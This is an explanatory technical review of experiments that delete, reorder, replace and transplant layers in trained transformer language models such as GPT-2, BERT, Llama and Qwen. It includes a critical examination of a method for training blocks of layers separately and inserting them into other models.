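# Are transformer layers self-contained modules? Evidence from moving layers within and between trained models

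## What would it mean for a transformer layer to be self-contained?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for language models. The body of a transformer is a stack of layers that share the same design, but training gives each layer different weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The smallest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

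A transformer's layers share a design, so they take in and put out arrays of the same shape. An engineer can therefore move a layer to another position in a trained model, or into another model of the same design and width, and the program will still run, though the model may predict text less well. If the model still predicts well, the layer looks like a module, a part that keeps its function when its surroundings change. Otherwise, the layer's function depends on the particular layers around it, which were trained with it.

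### One token's path through a layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. This vector then travels up the stack. Each layer changes it twice, first with attention and then with a feed-forward network:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, using three learned linear maps. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the values with those weights, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the token's vector. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in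 parallel, each with its own maps.

The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. A linear map first expands the vector, usually to four times its length. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number in the vector, and a second linear map returns the vector to its original length.

Because of the "x +" in both equations, each step adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at the top of the stack is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through linear maps and writes back to it through others, and whatever layer 3 writes is still there for layer 9 unless a layer in between cancels it. A layer's contribution is the stream after it minus the stream before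 it, which is how *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures it.

This additive form is the main reason to expect that layers might be separable. Removing layer 5 takes one term out of the sum, but the rest of the stream still reaches layer 6. However, layer 6 and every layer above it compute their own terms from the stream they receive, so one missing term changes all the later ones.

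### GPT-2, BERT and T5

Transformers come in three families, which differ in the tokens that attention can reach.

GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, a single stack of layers that predicts the next token. Its attention is causal, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "she sat on the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can include information from "she sat on the" but not from "river". Without this restriction, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

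Google's BERT is an encoder-only model. It is also a single stack (12 layers in the base version), but it builds a representation of a finished text. Its attention is bidirectional, so "bank" can draw on "river" from the first layer onward. Next-token prediction would be trivial in such a model because the next token is already visible. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides.

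T5 is an encoder–decoder model. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a baseline version with 12 layers in each of its two stacks. The encoder reads the input with bidirectional attention, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time with causal attention. Each decoder layer also has a cross-attention step between its causal attention and its feed-forward network. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder's stream and its keys and values from the encoder's final output. A T5 decoder layer therefore has two inputs, while a GPT-2 or BERT layer has one. All of T5's layers also share one set of position parameters, so even an encoder layer depends on a few parameters that are not its own.

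### Where the normalization goes

The two update equations leave out one component. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each number. It keeps vectors at a steady size, and designers have put it in two different places. For the attention step (the feed-forward step follows the same pattern):

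Post-norm: x′ = Norm(x + Attention(x))

Pre-norm: x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

Vaswani and colleagues used post-norm. BERT is post-norm too, since Devlin and colleagues describe their implementation as "almost identical to the original". GPT-2 and T5 are pre-norm. (One widely used analysis, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, lists GPT-2 in passing among the post-norm models. But Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, state that they moved normalization to the input of each sub-block.)

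Xiong and colleagues also explain why the field switched from post-norm to pre-norm. At the start of training, a post-norm model has large gradients near its output, which make training unstable unless the learning rate starts very low and rises slowly. Pre-norm models don't have this problem. Fedus, Narang and colleagues wrote in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) that all current implementations had adopted pre-norm.

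The placement of the normalization matters when moving layers because only a pre-norm stream is a plain sum. In a post-norm model, every layer rescales the whole stream twice, including what earlier layers added, so moving a layer also moves two rescalings. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) makes the related point that post-norm models rely less heavily on the residual connection.

Pre-norm layers are not independent of one another either. Each layer divides its input, the current residual stream, by the stream's spread, so when one layer adds a very large vector, later layers receive everything else in the stream at a smaller scale. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes normalization as a source of interconnection between components. It also reports that fine-tuning can remove normalization from every GPT-2 model, raising the loss of the largest by only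 0.03, so the dependence is probably not fundamental to those models.

GPT-2 and BERT differ in attention, normalization and training task. If BERT's layers turn out to be harder to move, bidirectional attention is only one possible cause. T5's encoder helps separate the effects of attention and normalization because it is bidirectional like BERT but pre-norm like GPT-2.

### Measuring the damage

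After moving a layer, an experimenter has to measure how much worse the model has become. Two measures recur.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

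A small change in loss changes perplexity by roughly the same fraction, so the 0.03 in the normalization result is a change of about 3%. For comparison, when Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, deleted layer 5 from the 24-layer version of GPT-2, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose about 5%, from 19.19 to 20.17. BERT doesn't predict the next token, so experimenters have to use its loss on hidden tokens or its accuracy on some task, and neither is directly comparable with GPT-2's perplexity.

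KL divergence compares the altered model with the original instead of with the text. If the original assigns probability p to a possible next token and the altered model assigns it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the original and 0.6 and 0.4 in the altered model, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Identical distributions give zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models in this example gives about 0.10. As a rule of thumb, Garcia treats an average below 0.05 as negligible and one of 0.10 or more as a sign that two layers compute meaningfully different functions.

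Perplexity can fall even when KL divergence is well above zero. This happens in the example if the correct token is the one whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, because the alteration then improved the prediction. KL divergence is the stricter test of whether a layer's function has survived, but perplexity is a better guide to whether the model still performs well.

### Four meanings of "self-contained"

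People who call layers modular may have any of these claims in mind:

- The rest of the model works without the layer.
- The layer works at another depth in the same model.
- The layer works in another checkpoint (the saved weights of a model at one point in its training).
- Training the layer apart from the rest of the model still produces a layer that works there.

Researchers test these claims with a few operations on the weights. In the table, the donor is the model that layers come from, and the recipient is the model they go into.

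| Operation | What the experimenter does | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Removes a layer and connects its neighbours | How much the model depends on that layer's contribution |
| Replacement | Overwrites one layer with a copy of another | Whether the copied layer can do the other's work in its place |
| Interchange | Exchanges two layers, so that both still run | Whether the order of the two layers matters |
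| Transplant | Copies the weights of one or more layers from a donor into a recipient | Whether the layers keep their function among the recipient's layers |
| Stitching | Joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another through a small learned map | Whether the upper part can use the lower part's vectors after a simple translation |

Deletion, replacement and interchange need only one trained model and no further training. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, for example, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers of frozen models, ran them out of order and ran them in parallel. Garcia finds that replacement and interchange can give conflicting results for the same model, even though they look like two versions of one test.

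*Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) distinguishes between the extraction position of a transplanted block of layers, the depth it comes from, and its insertion position, the depth where it ends up. A transplant, which some papers call a graft, is in place when the two positions match and displaced when they differ. A displaced transplant tests a change of depth and a change of model at once. After the transplant, many experiments add recovery fine-tuning, which is further training to repair the fit between old and new layers.

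### Why one test does not stand in for another

Deleting a layer does little harm if it adds almost nothing to the stream at its own depth. At another depth, the same layer would receive different vectors and might add a great deal. Conversely, two neighbouring layers might perform nearly the same refinement, so that a copy of one works well in place of the other, yet deleting either could still harm the model because the refinement has to be applied twice.

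A layer's success at another depth also does little to show that it would work in another checkpoint. If someone renumbered the 768 positions of GPT-2's residual stream, and reordered every weight that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the copy would behave exactly like the original. Its layers would tolerate moves within their own stack equally well. But a layer from the original would fail in the copy, because it would read each piece of information from the wrong position. Elhage and colleagues argue more generally that the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating all of it, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to use the same coordinates.

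A transplant can succeed for trivial reasons. If the donor and recipient are the same checkpoint, transplanting a layer into its original position changes nothing, so every layer passes, even those that would break the model if moved one position higher. Similarly, if the recipient is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the donor, the transplant changes very little. A successful transplant is therefore informative only to the extent that the two checkpoints have diverged.

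None of these tests bears directly on separate training, since a layer that can be moved freely may still have been trained jointly with every other layer. Al-Zuraiqi points out that separate training also requires extra components, because a block of layers takes in and outputs vectors, not text or predictions that can be scored. Al-Zuraiqi therefore places the block between a frozen copy of the recipient's embedding and an output head that predicts tokens. A block that trains well in this setup has learned to process raw embeddings and produce vectors for an output head, but in the middle of a stack it would receive vectors from earlier layers and pass its output to later ones.

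### What further training does to a test

If a moved layer works immediately, with all weights frozen, that is strong evidence that it kept its function. Failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layer may have kept its function but use different coordinates. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that plugging layers in directly fails even between networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons, because of the same renumbering problem.

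Training after the move corrects the mismatch in coordinates, but the moved layer can also learn a new function, or the layers around it can learn to do without it. Bansal and colleagues show that when the lower part of one network is joined to the upper part of another and the upper part is then fine-tuned freely, the combined network can perform about equally well whether the lower part was trained or random.

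In stitching, the experimenter freezes both networks and trains only a map between them, which is usually linear and so has little capacity to learn the task alone. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched a randomly initialized network to a trained one, and the result performed poorly, as expected. But the results can be misleading even with a linear map. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image classifiers a stitch could reach high accuracy between layers that were far apart.

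In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a simpler check by stitching layers within a single image classifier and recording which layer measured as most similar to each one. Each layer should be most similar to itself. When they trained the stitch to classify images correctly, this held for only 24% of layers in a small vision transformer and 64% in a convolutional network. When they fitted the stitch to reproduce the vectors that the upper part normally receives, it held for all of them. Their explanation is that a stitch trained on the task finds vectors unlike any the upper part has received before, which happen to produce the right labels.

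If a small linear map can do this, recovery fine-tuning of whole layers can do far more, so a good score afterward proves little on its own. One control puts a block with random weights in the same position and applies the same fine-tuning. Another deletes the block and fine-tunes the remaining layers. Only the improvement over both controls can be attributed to the transplanted layers.

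## How far can the layers of one trained model be moved, and why?

All the layers of one trained model already use the same coordinates, so if an experimenter moves them with the weights frozen, any loss of performance comes from the new arrangement.

### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2 and BERT

In mid-2024, Sun and colleagues ran a wide range of these experiments, mainly on Llama2-7B, a decoder-only model from Meta with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. In each experiment they left the layers at the bottom and top of the stack alone and changed how the model ran the block in between. They started with a small block in the middle and widened it until it covered nearly the whole stack.

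They tried six ways of running the block, listed here from least to most harmful:

| Variant | What the model does with the middle layers | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looped parallel | Runs them all on the same input, averages the outputs and feeds the average back in, three times in total | Least harm in both models |
| Random order | Runs each once, in a shuffled order (average of 10 shuffles) | Close behind looped parallel |
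| Reverse order | Runs each once, from last to first | Worse than random order |
| Parallel | Runs them all on the same input once and averages the outputs | Worse than reverse order |
| Skip | Runs none of them | Worse still, but the decline is gradual |
| Middle repeat | Runs the central layer again and again in place of the others | Drops quickly to the level of guessing |

The Llama 2 scores come from five benchmarks, rescaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches the intact model. The BERT scores come from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The standard GLUE procedure fine-tunes the model on each task, so BERT, unlike Llama 2, could adapt to its new layer arrangement. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT with its layers frozen and only an output layer trained, and looped parallel still sometimes beat the intact model.

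Random order probably beats reverse order because reversal flips the order of every pair of middle layers, while a shuffle leaves about half of the pairs in their original order. Looping may help because some layers are useful only after they receive another layer's output. When the layers run in parallel, that output reaches them only on the next pass. The best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, which fits this explanation.

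The results carry over to some other models. Llama 2 models with 40 and 80 layers lost about as much performance as the 32-layer one when the same fraction of layers was missing, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was more fragile, especially when the order of its layers changed.

### Shared coordinates, different work

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, meaning that they encode information in the residual stream in the same way. A middle layer can therefore use input from a different depth than usual. For example, layer 6 of Llama2-7B normally receives the output of layer 5. The model still performed fairly well when layer 6 received layer 4's output instead, whether layer 5 ran after layer 6 or was skipped. Similar changes to the first few layers had a catastrophic effect on performance.

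They also measured the cosine similarity between the stream's vectors at different depths. In the 40-layer Llama 2, the vectors fell into distinct groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last layer or two. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because the stream is a running sum and its vectors at nearby depths share most of their terms however the layers encode information. But in Llama2-7B the groups match the depths at which the model tolerates skipping and swapping, and the authors give that match more weight than the similarities.

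Layers that share a space could still compute different functions. The middle layers do, because replacing them all with copies of one of them ruined the model. The size of the damage exaggerates how much they differ, though, since skipping the block also removes the other layers' functions and does far less harm. The extra harm must come from the copies. A correction that helps once can do damage when a layer applies it five times. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the central layer made the vectors drift apart from one depth to the next, and that their variance exploded in the last two layers.

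A milder version of this appears in GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers. Removing layer 5 raises perplexity by 5.1%. When Garcia instead replaced layer 5 with a second copy of layer 4, perplexity rose by 6.6%.

Running layers in parallel hurt arithmetic most. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, collapsed, while scores on tests of common sense declined gradually. On a GSM8K question about the total cost of three sets of clothes, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up every multiplication correctly but got the products wrong, giving $50.50 for 3 × $16.50 and $142 for 3 × $42. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the order of layers within a single pass because later layers use intermediate results computed by earlier ones, which is impossible when those layers run in parallel.

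Their experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. After a small disturbance, a model still answers a multiple-choice question correctly as long as the right option ranks highest, but a sum requires one exact answer. When Garcia deleted a single layer from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests but only 75% on LAMBADA. That test involves no arithmetic, but it requires the exact last word of a passage. Both explanations may be partly right.

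### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes. At every depth, they either deleted one layer or swapped it with the next, then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text. They used four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout training.

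The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it left the models almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers did the same to Pythia but had a much smaller effect on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported a similar pattern for deletion, in which only the first layer was crucial and removing any other barely raised perplexity.

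In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. They suspect, but didn't test, that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia because its layers are smaller and because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

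They also propose that every model works through four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine tokens that belong to one word or name. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. **Feature engineering.** Up to about the halfway point, layers build up information about the text. If one applies the model's output layer to the stream at these depths, the resulting predictions are still far from the final ones.
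3. **Prediction ensembling.** In the second half, many neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens act together, so losing a few of them matters little.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common than those that raise it, and the feed-forward networks add their largest vectors.

If this is right, a layer should tolerate moves within its stage better than moves out of it. Swapping neighbouring layers can't test this, since each layer moves by only one position. The paper describes its evidence as tentative and the boundaries between stages as fuzzy. It is much better established that the layers at both ends are fragile than that the middle layers divide into stages.

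### Why skip connections make order matter less

Write g_i(x) for everything that layer i adds to the stream when it receives x. If layer i runs first and layer j second, the output is

x + g_i(x) + g_j(x + g_i(x)).

Suppose that layer j would have added the same vector whether or not layer i had run. The output would then be x + g_i(x) + g_j(x), which is the same in either order. So the order matters only through the term

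g_j(x + g_i(x)) − g_j(x),

which is the change that layer i causes in layer j's contribution, and through its counterpart with i and j exchanged.

A toy example with single numbers makes the sizes clearer. Let x = 1, g₁(x) = 0.1x and g₂(x) = 0.2x².

| Operation | Calculation | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order | 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1² | 1.342 | – |
| Interchange | 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 | 1.320 | −0.022 |
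| Delete layer 1 | 1 + 0.2 × 1² | 1.200 | −0.142 |
| Overwrite layer 1 with layer 2 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2² | 1.488 | +0.146 |

Without any interaction between the layers, both orders would give 1.3. The interaction adds 0.042 in the normal order and 0.020 in the other, so swapping the layers changes the result by only the difference, 0.022. Overwriting layer 1 changes it more than six times as much because it replaces one whole contribution with a different one. Overwriting would change nothing if the two functions were identical.

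Without skip connections, each layer's output replaces the stream. The normal order now gives g₂(g₁(1)) = 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, and the reverse gives g₁(g₂(1)) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020, which is ten times as large.

For real layers, Garcia approximates the effect of order with the Jacobian J of each layer, the matrix that gives the change in the layer's contribution per small change in its input. The outputs of the two orders differ by about J_j g_i(x) − J_i g_j(x). In the toy example this is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020, close to the exact 0.022. The difference is small if the layers respond weakly to changes in their input, if they are nearly the same function, or if the two products cancel.

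Garcia also measured the largest factor by which each layer of GPT-2-Medium can stretch a small change. It is about 18 for layer 0, which helps explain why the first layer can't be moved safely. For layers 4 to 8 it is between 1.2 and 1.5, which is still large enough for neighbouring layers to interact strongly. But this factor applies only to the direction a layer stretches most, and the previous layer's contribution rarely points in that direction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the leading directions of adjacent layers line up little better than chance, except in the middle of the trained language model OLMo, where the alignment peaks at 3.8 times the baseline.

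The most direct test of skip connections comes from small image networks. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why swapping adjacent layers lowered BERT's performance by only about 2% on average. BERT failed to train without skip connections, so they instead trained three convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits: a plain one, one with layer normalization, and one with skip connections. Swapping adjacent layers lowered the plain network's accuracy to chance, and layer normalization didn't help. The network with skip connections lost almost none of its accuracy of about 99%.

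These networks are tiny, their task is easy, and they contain no attention. Zhao and colleagues leave the role of attention open. But the experiment changes one component at a time, unlike the studies of large models. Sun and colleagues only hypothesized that skip connections play a role, and Lad and colleagues inferred that role from earlier work on image networks.

Some trained models depend heavily on the order of their layers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) rearranged the layers of models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the layers lowered average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them lowered it to 0.682. A complete reversal also moves the first and last layers, which Sun and colleagues kept in place, so part of the drop may come from moving those two layers.

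### Replacement and interchange in newer models

The studies of language models from 2021 to 2024 left the impression that middle layers are broadly exchangeable. In May 2026, Garcia showed that the answer depends on what "exchangeable" means, and on the model. The paper defines two distances between layers i and j:

d_replace(i, j) = the larger of KL(M ‖ M with i overwritten by j) and KL(M ‖ M with j overwritten by i)

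d_interchange(i, j) = KL(M ‖ M with i and j exchanged)

Here M is the original model, and each KL divergence is averaged over a set of prompts. Taking the larger value means two layers count as close only if each can replace the other. This raises the replacement distances but hardly changes which pairs are closest.

Garcia measured replacement for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium. The distance was below 0.05 for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest, at 0.036, and nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. Layers 0 and 1 were 2.60 apart. For the closest pairs in this model, interchange gave about the same distances as replacement.

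Two layers can do nearly the same job with different weights, as layers 4 and 5 do. When Garcia averaged the weights of these two layers and put the result in both positions, the divergence was 1.85, about 51 times the divergence from replacing one with the other.

Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B are similar in size and design, but their layers differ in how well they can replace each other. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart in Qwen3-8B. All had a replacement distance of at least 0.10, but 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10. For example, layers 25 and 26 had a replacement distance of 0.334 and an interchange distance of 0.056, so their order matters little, but neither can replace the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 adjacent pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05.

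Some of this contrast may come from differences in measurement. Garcia used 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. With an earlier, smaller set of prompts, Qwen3-8B's best interchange distance was 0.018 instead of 0.056, so the choice of prompts can change a distance threefold.

The pruning results are easier to compare, because both models faced the same test text. Garcia gave each layer a score equal to its distance from its closest partner, then removed the layers with the lowest scores. The table shows the rise in perplexity:

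| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B, interchange | Qwen3-8B, replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, interchange | Llama-3.1-8B, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | 85.0% | 84.7% |

The interchange figures for three and five layers of Qwen3-8B come from choosing only among layers 15 to 21. Choosing layers spread across the stack led to degradation of 15.3% and 55.1%, still far less than choosing by replacement. Replacement did worse on this model than a random choice, which led to degradation of 6.6% for one layer and 17.2% for three. On Llama-3.1-8B, both distances did only slightly better than a random choice of three layers (40.4% degradation), but far better than a random choice of five (142.1%).

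So a small distance does not always mean that a model can do without a layer. Across pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance correlates better than interchange distance with the damage from removing layers (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62). It fails at pruning because pruning uses only the pairs with the smallest distances, and for replacement distance these include late layers that the model needs. In GPT-2-Medium the correlation is −0.23, which means that pruning closer pairs did slightly more damage, although Garcia presents this result as support for the method.

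### How training changes the picture

Garcia also followed two Pythia models through training and measured how much the replacement distance exceeded the interchange distance, averaged over adjacent layers. This gap grew from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end in the 410-million-parameter model. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily.

Some growth in the gap is inevitable, because an untrained model makes nearly uniform predictions, so rearranging its layers disrupts little. But the gap was still absent at step 1,000, after the larger model had begun to learn. Averaged over pairs up to three positions apart, it was −0.005 at that step and 0.347 at step 143,000. A few specialized layers account for much of the average. At the end of training, the median gap between adjacent layers in the larger model was 0.067, while the largest was 2.36.

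How far apart the layers are in the stack also matters. In Qwen3-8B, interchange distance was on average 37% of replacement distance for neighbours and 96% for layers three positions apart. Exchanging distant layers also changes their order relative to every layer in between, so more interaction terms are involved. Garcia found the same trend in small models trained from scratch with two different position encodings. In those models, interchange did more harm than replacement for typical pairs three positions apart. Position encoding therefore seems to matter less than distance and training time, although the largest of these models had only 152 million parameters.

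Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked deletion in the same way, removing one layer at a time at five checkpoints in each of five training runs and counting how often the model's top prediction changed. The ranking of layers from least to most sensitive was fairly stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between successive checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and the last. The sensitivities changed much more, and about a fifth of the layers accounted for roughly two thirds of the total change.

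In a separate set of six training runs of a small Pythia model, deleting a layer changed 29% of top predictions early in training and 37% at the end. Tao and colleagues attributed the rise to the layers' own contributions, which grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the residual stream, while the rest of the network became slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. Larger contributions would also make replacement more harmful, which fits the growing gap in Garcia's Pythia models. In OLMo-2 7B, however, deleting a layer did less harm at the end of training than near the start.

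## Can a block of layers be trained alone and inserted into a model?

In the rearrangement experiments, every layer had been trained together with its neighbours. In January 2026, Al-Zuraiqi tested whether a few layers could be taken out of a pretrained model, trained by themselves on new text, and inserted into a model as a finished part. If this worked, a hospital could train a block of layers on patient records and share only the block, and another organization could add it to its own copy of the model without seeing the records.

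Al-Zuraiqi reports that inserting a separately trained block of layers works on three decoder-only models and beats the usual fine-tuning methods by a wide margin. But the reported numbers conflict with each other, and the experiments lack the controls needed to show whether training the block separately helped.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Copy three consecutive layers from the middle of a pretrained model. Al-Zuraiqi recommends starting a third of the way up, which in GPT-2 means layers 4 to 6, counting from 0.
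2. Place the three layers between the model's embedding, which stays frozen, and its output head. Train them to predict the next token for five epochs, meaning five passes through the training text.
3. Save the trained weights in a file, along with the name of the original model, the layers' old positions, the training settings and a code for checking compatibility.
4. Load the file into a recipient with the same stream width, compatible attention heads, and the same types of normalization and activation function.
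5. Train the inserted layers a little more, together with a few parts around them, while the rest of the recipient stays frozen. This is the recovery fine-tuning.

The main training set was small, with 1,000 samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The samples averaged 156 tokens each, or about 156,000 tokens in total. The test set had 100 samples.

In step 2 the block reads raw embeddings, although it will later sit among other layers. Researchers have found ways to train blocks separately that avoid much of this mismatch. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides a model into K blocks, F₁ to F_K, and computes

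h_k = F_k(sg[h_{k−1}]),

where h_k is the output of block k. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient": the numbers pass upward as usual, but no training signal passes back down. Every block except the last has its own small prediction network and learns only from that network's loss. A middle block therefore trains on the vectors that the blocks below it actually produce. Al-Zuraiqi trains every donor as if it were F₁, wherever it will end up.

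*Puzzle* (2024), a method for redesigning language models to run more efficiently, trains each new block on the original model's activations at that depth. The block learns to reproduce the output of the block it will replace, so it needs no output head. In the finished model, its inputs still differ somewhat from those it was trained on, because they come from other new blocks that only approximate the originals.

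### Direct replacement and linear bridges

Al-Zuraiqi compared two ways of inserting the donor. In direct replacement, the donor's three layers overwrite three of the recipient's. Recovery fine-tuning then trains the donor's three layers and one neighbour on each side for three to five epochs. In GPT-2, these five layers hold 28.5% of the parameters.

The alternative puts a learned linear map, called a bridge, at each end of the donor:

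ψ_in(h) = hW_in + b_in

h_out = ψ_out(donor(ψ_in(h)))

In GPT-2, each W is a 768 × 768 matrix and each b is a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusts only the bridges for one epoch, then the bridges and the donor together for two more epochs. The neighbouring layers stay frozen, so this version trains 18.0% of the parameters.

The perplexities on GPT-2 were:

| Training samples | Direct replacement | Linear bridges |
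| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 31.30 | 41.48 |
| 500 | 27.52 | 37.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.99 | 38.68 |
| 2,000 | 29.12 | 40.22 |

With bridges, perplexity was 32–38% higher. Al-Zuraiqi suggests that causal attention keeps the vectors at neighbouring layers similar enough for a direct swap, and that a linear map is too restrictive to carry everything the donor has learned.

The comparison can't support this, because the two versions differ in more than the bridges. Each bridge starts as the identity map (W = I, b = 0), so both versions start as the same model. Direct replacement then also trains the two neighbouring layers, possibly for more epochs. The result shows that training two whole layers helps more than training two linear maps, as one would expect. Testing whether bridges help would require freezing the neighbours in both versions or training them in both.

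Another odd result is that more text didn't help. Both versions did best with 500 samples and got slightly worse with 1,000 and 2,000. If the donor were transferring knowledge of a domain to the recipient, four times as much text from that domain should have helped.

The bridges move further from the identity as the training set grows, which Al-Zuraiqi offers as evidence that donors learn something specific to their domain. The distance between W and I, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, rose from 4.79 with 100 samples to 13.70 with 2,000. (For scale, the identity matrix itself has a size of √768, about 27.7, by the same measure.) But the number of epochs was fixed, so 20 times as much text also meant about 20 times as many updates, and the bridges would probably have moved further whatever the donor had learned.

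The paper also gives a mathematical argument for bridges. According to Al-Zuraiqi's proposition, if the vectors at the insertion point have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with those the donor layers originally received, some linear map converts one set into the other with a relative error of at most ε.

This is not true in general. Suppose two tokens have the same vector h at the insertion point but different target vectors g₁ and g₂, each of length 1 and tilted away from h by an angle θ in opposite directions. A map gives only one output for h, and that output must be at least sin θ away from one of the two targets. If ε is 0.01, then cos θ is 0.99 and sin θ is 0.14, so the error is at least 14%, not 1%. The proposition also concerns the vectors that the layers received before extraction, but by the time of the transplant, step 2 has retrained the layers to read raw embeddings.

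### Comparisons with other training methods

Al-Zuraiqi compared the donor method with four common ways of adapting a model to new text. Full fine-tuning trains every weight. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices whose product it adds to the existing weights. IA³ trains only vectors that rescale the model's activations. Top-K trains the parameters with the largest gradients. The untrained row below shows the pretrained model with no adaptation. All numbers are perplexities:

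| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | GPT-OSS-20B (20.9 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | 17.33 | 54.15 | 34.56 |
| LoRA | 668.40 | 460.41 | 98.37 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,352.05 | 788.36 | – |
| Top-K | 2,021.55 | 1,157.83 | 365.83 |
| IA³ | – | 2,019.41 | 214.99 |
| Untrained | 697.76 | 1,493.16 | 397.78 |

TinyLlama is a small open model that follows the design of Meta's Llama. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI. Unlike GPT-2, it has 32 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks four of them for each token (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

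By these figures, the donor's perplexity is 2.8 to 38.6 times lower than LoRA's. Al-Zuraiqi also reports that the donor trains 2.3 to 28.2 times faster.

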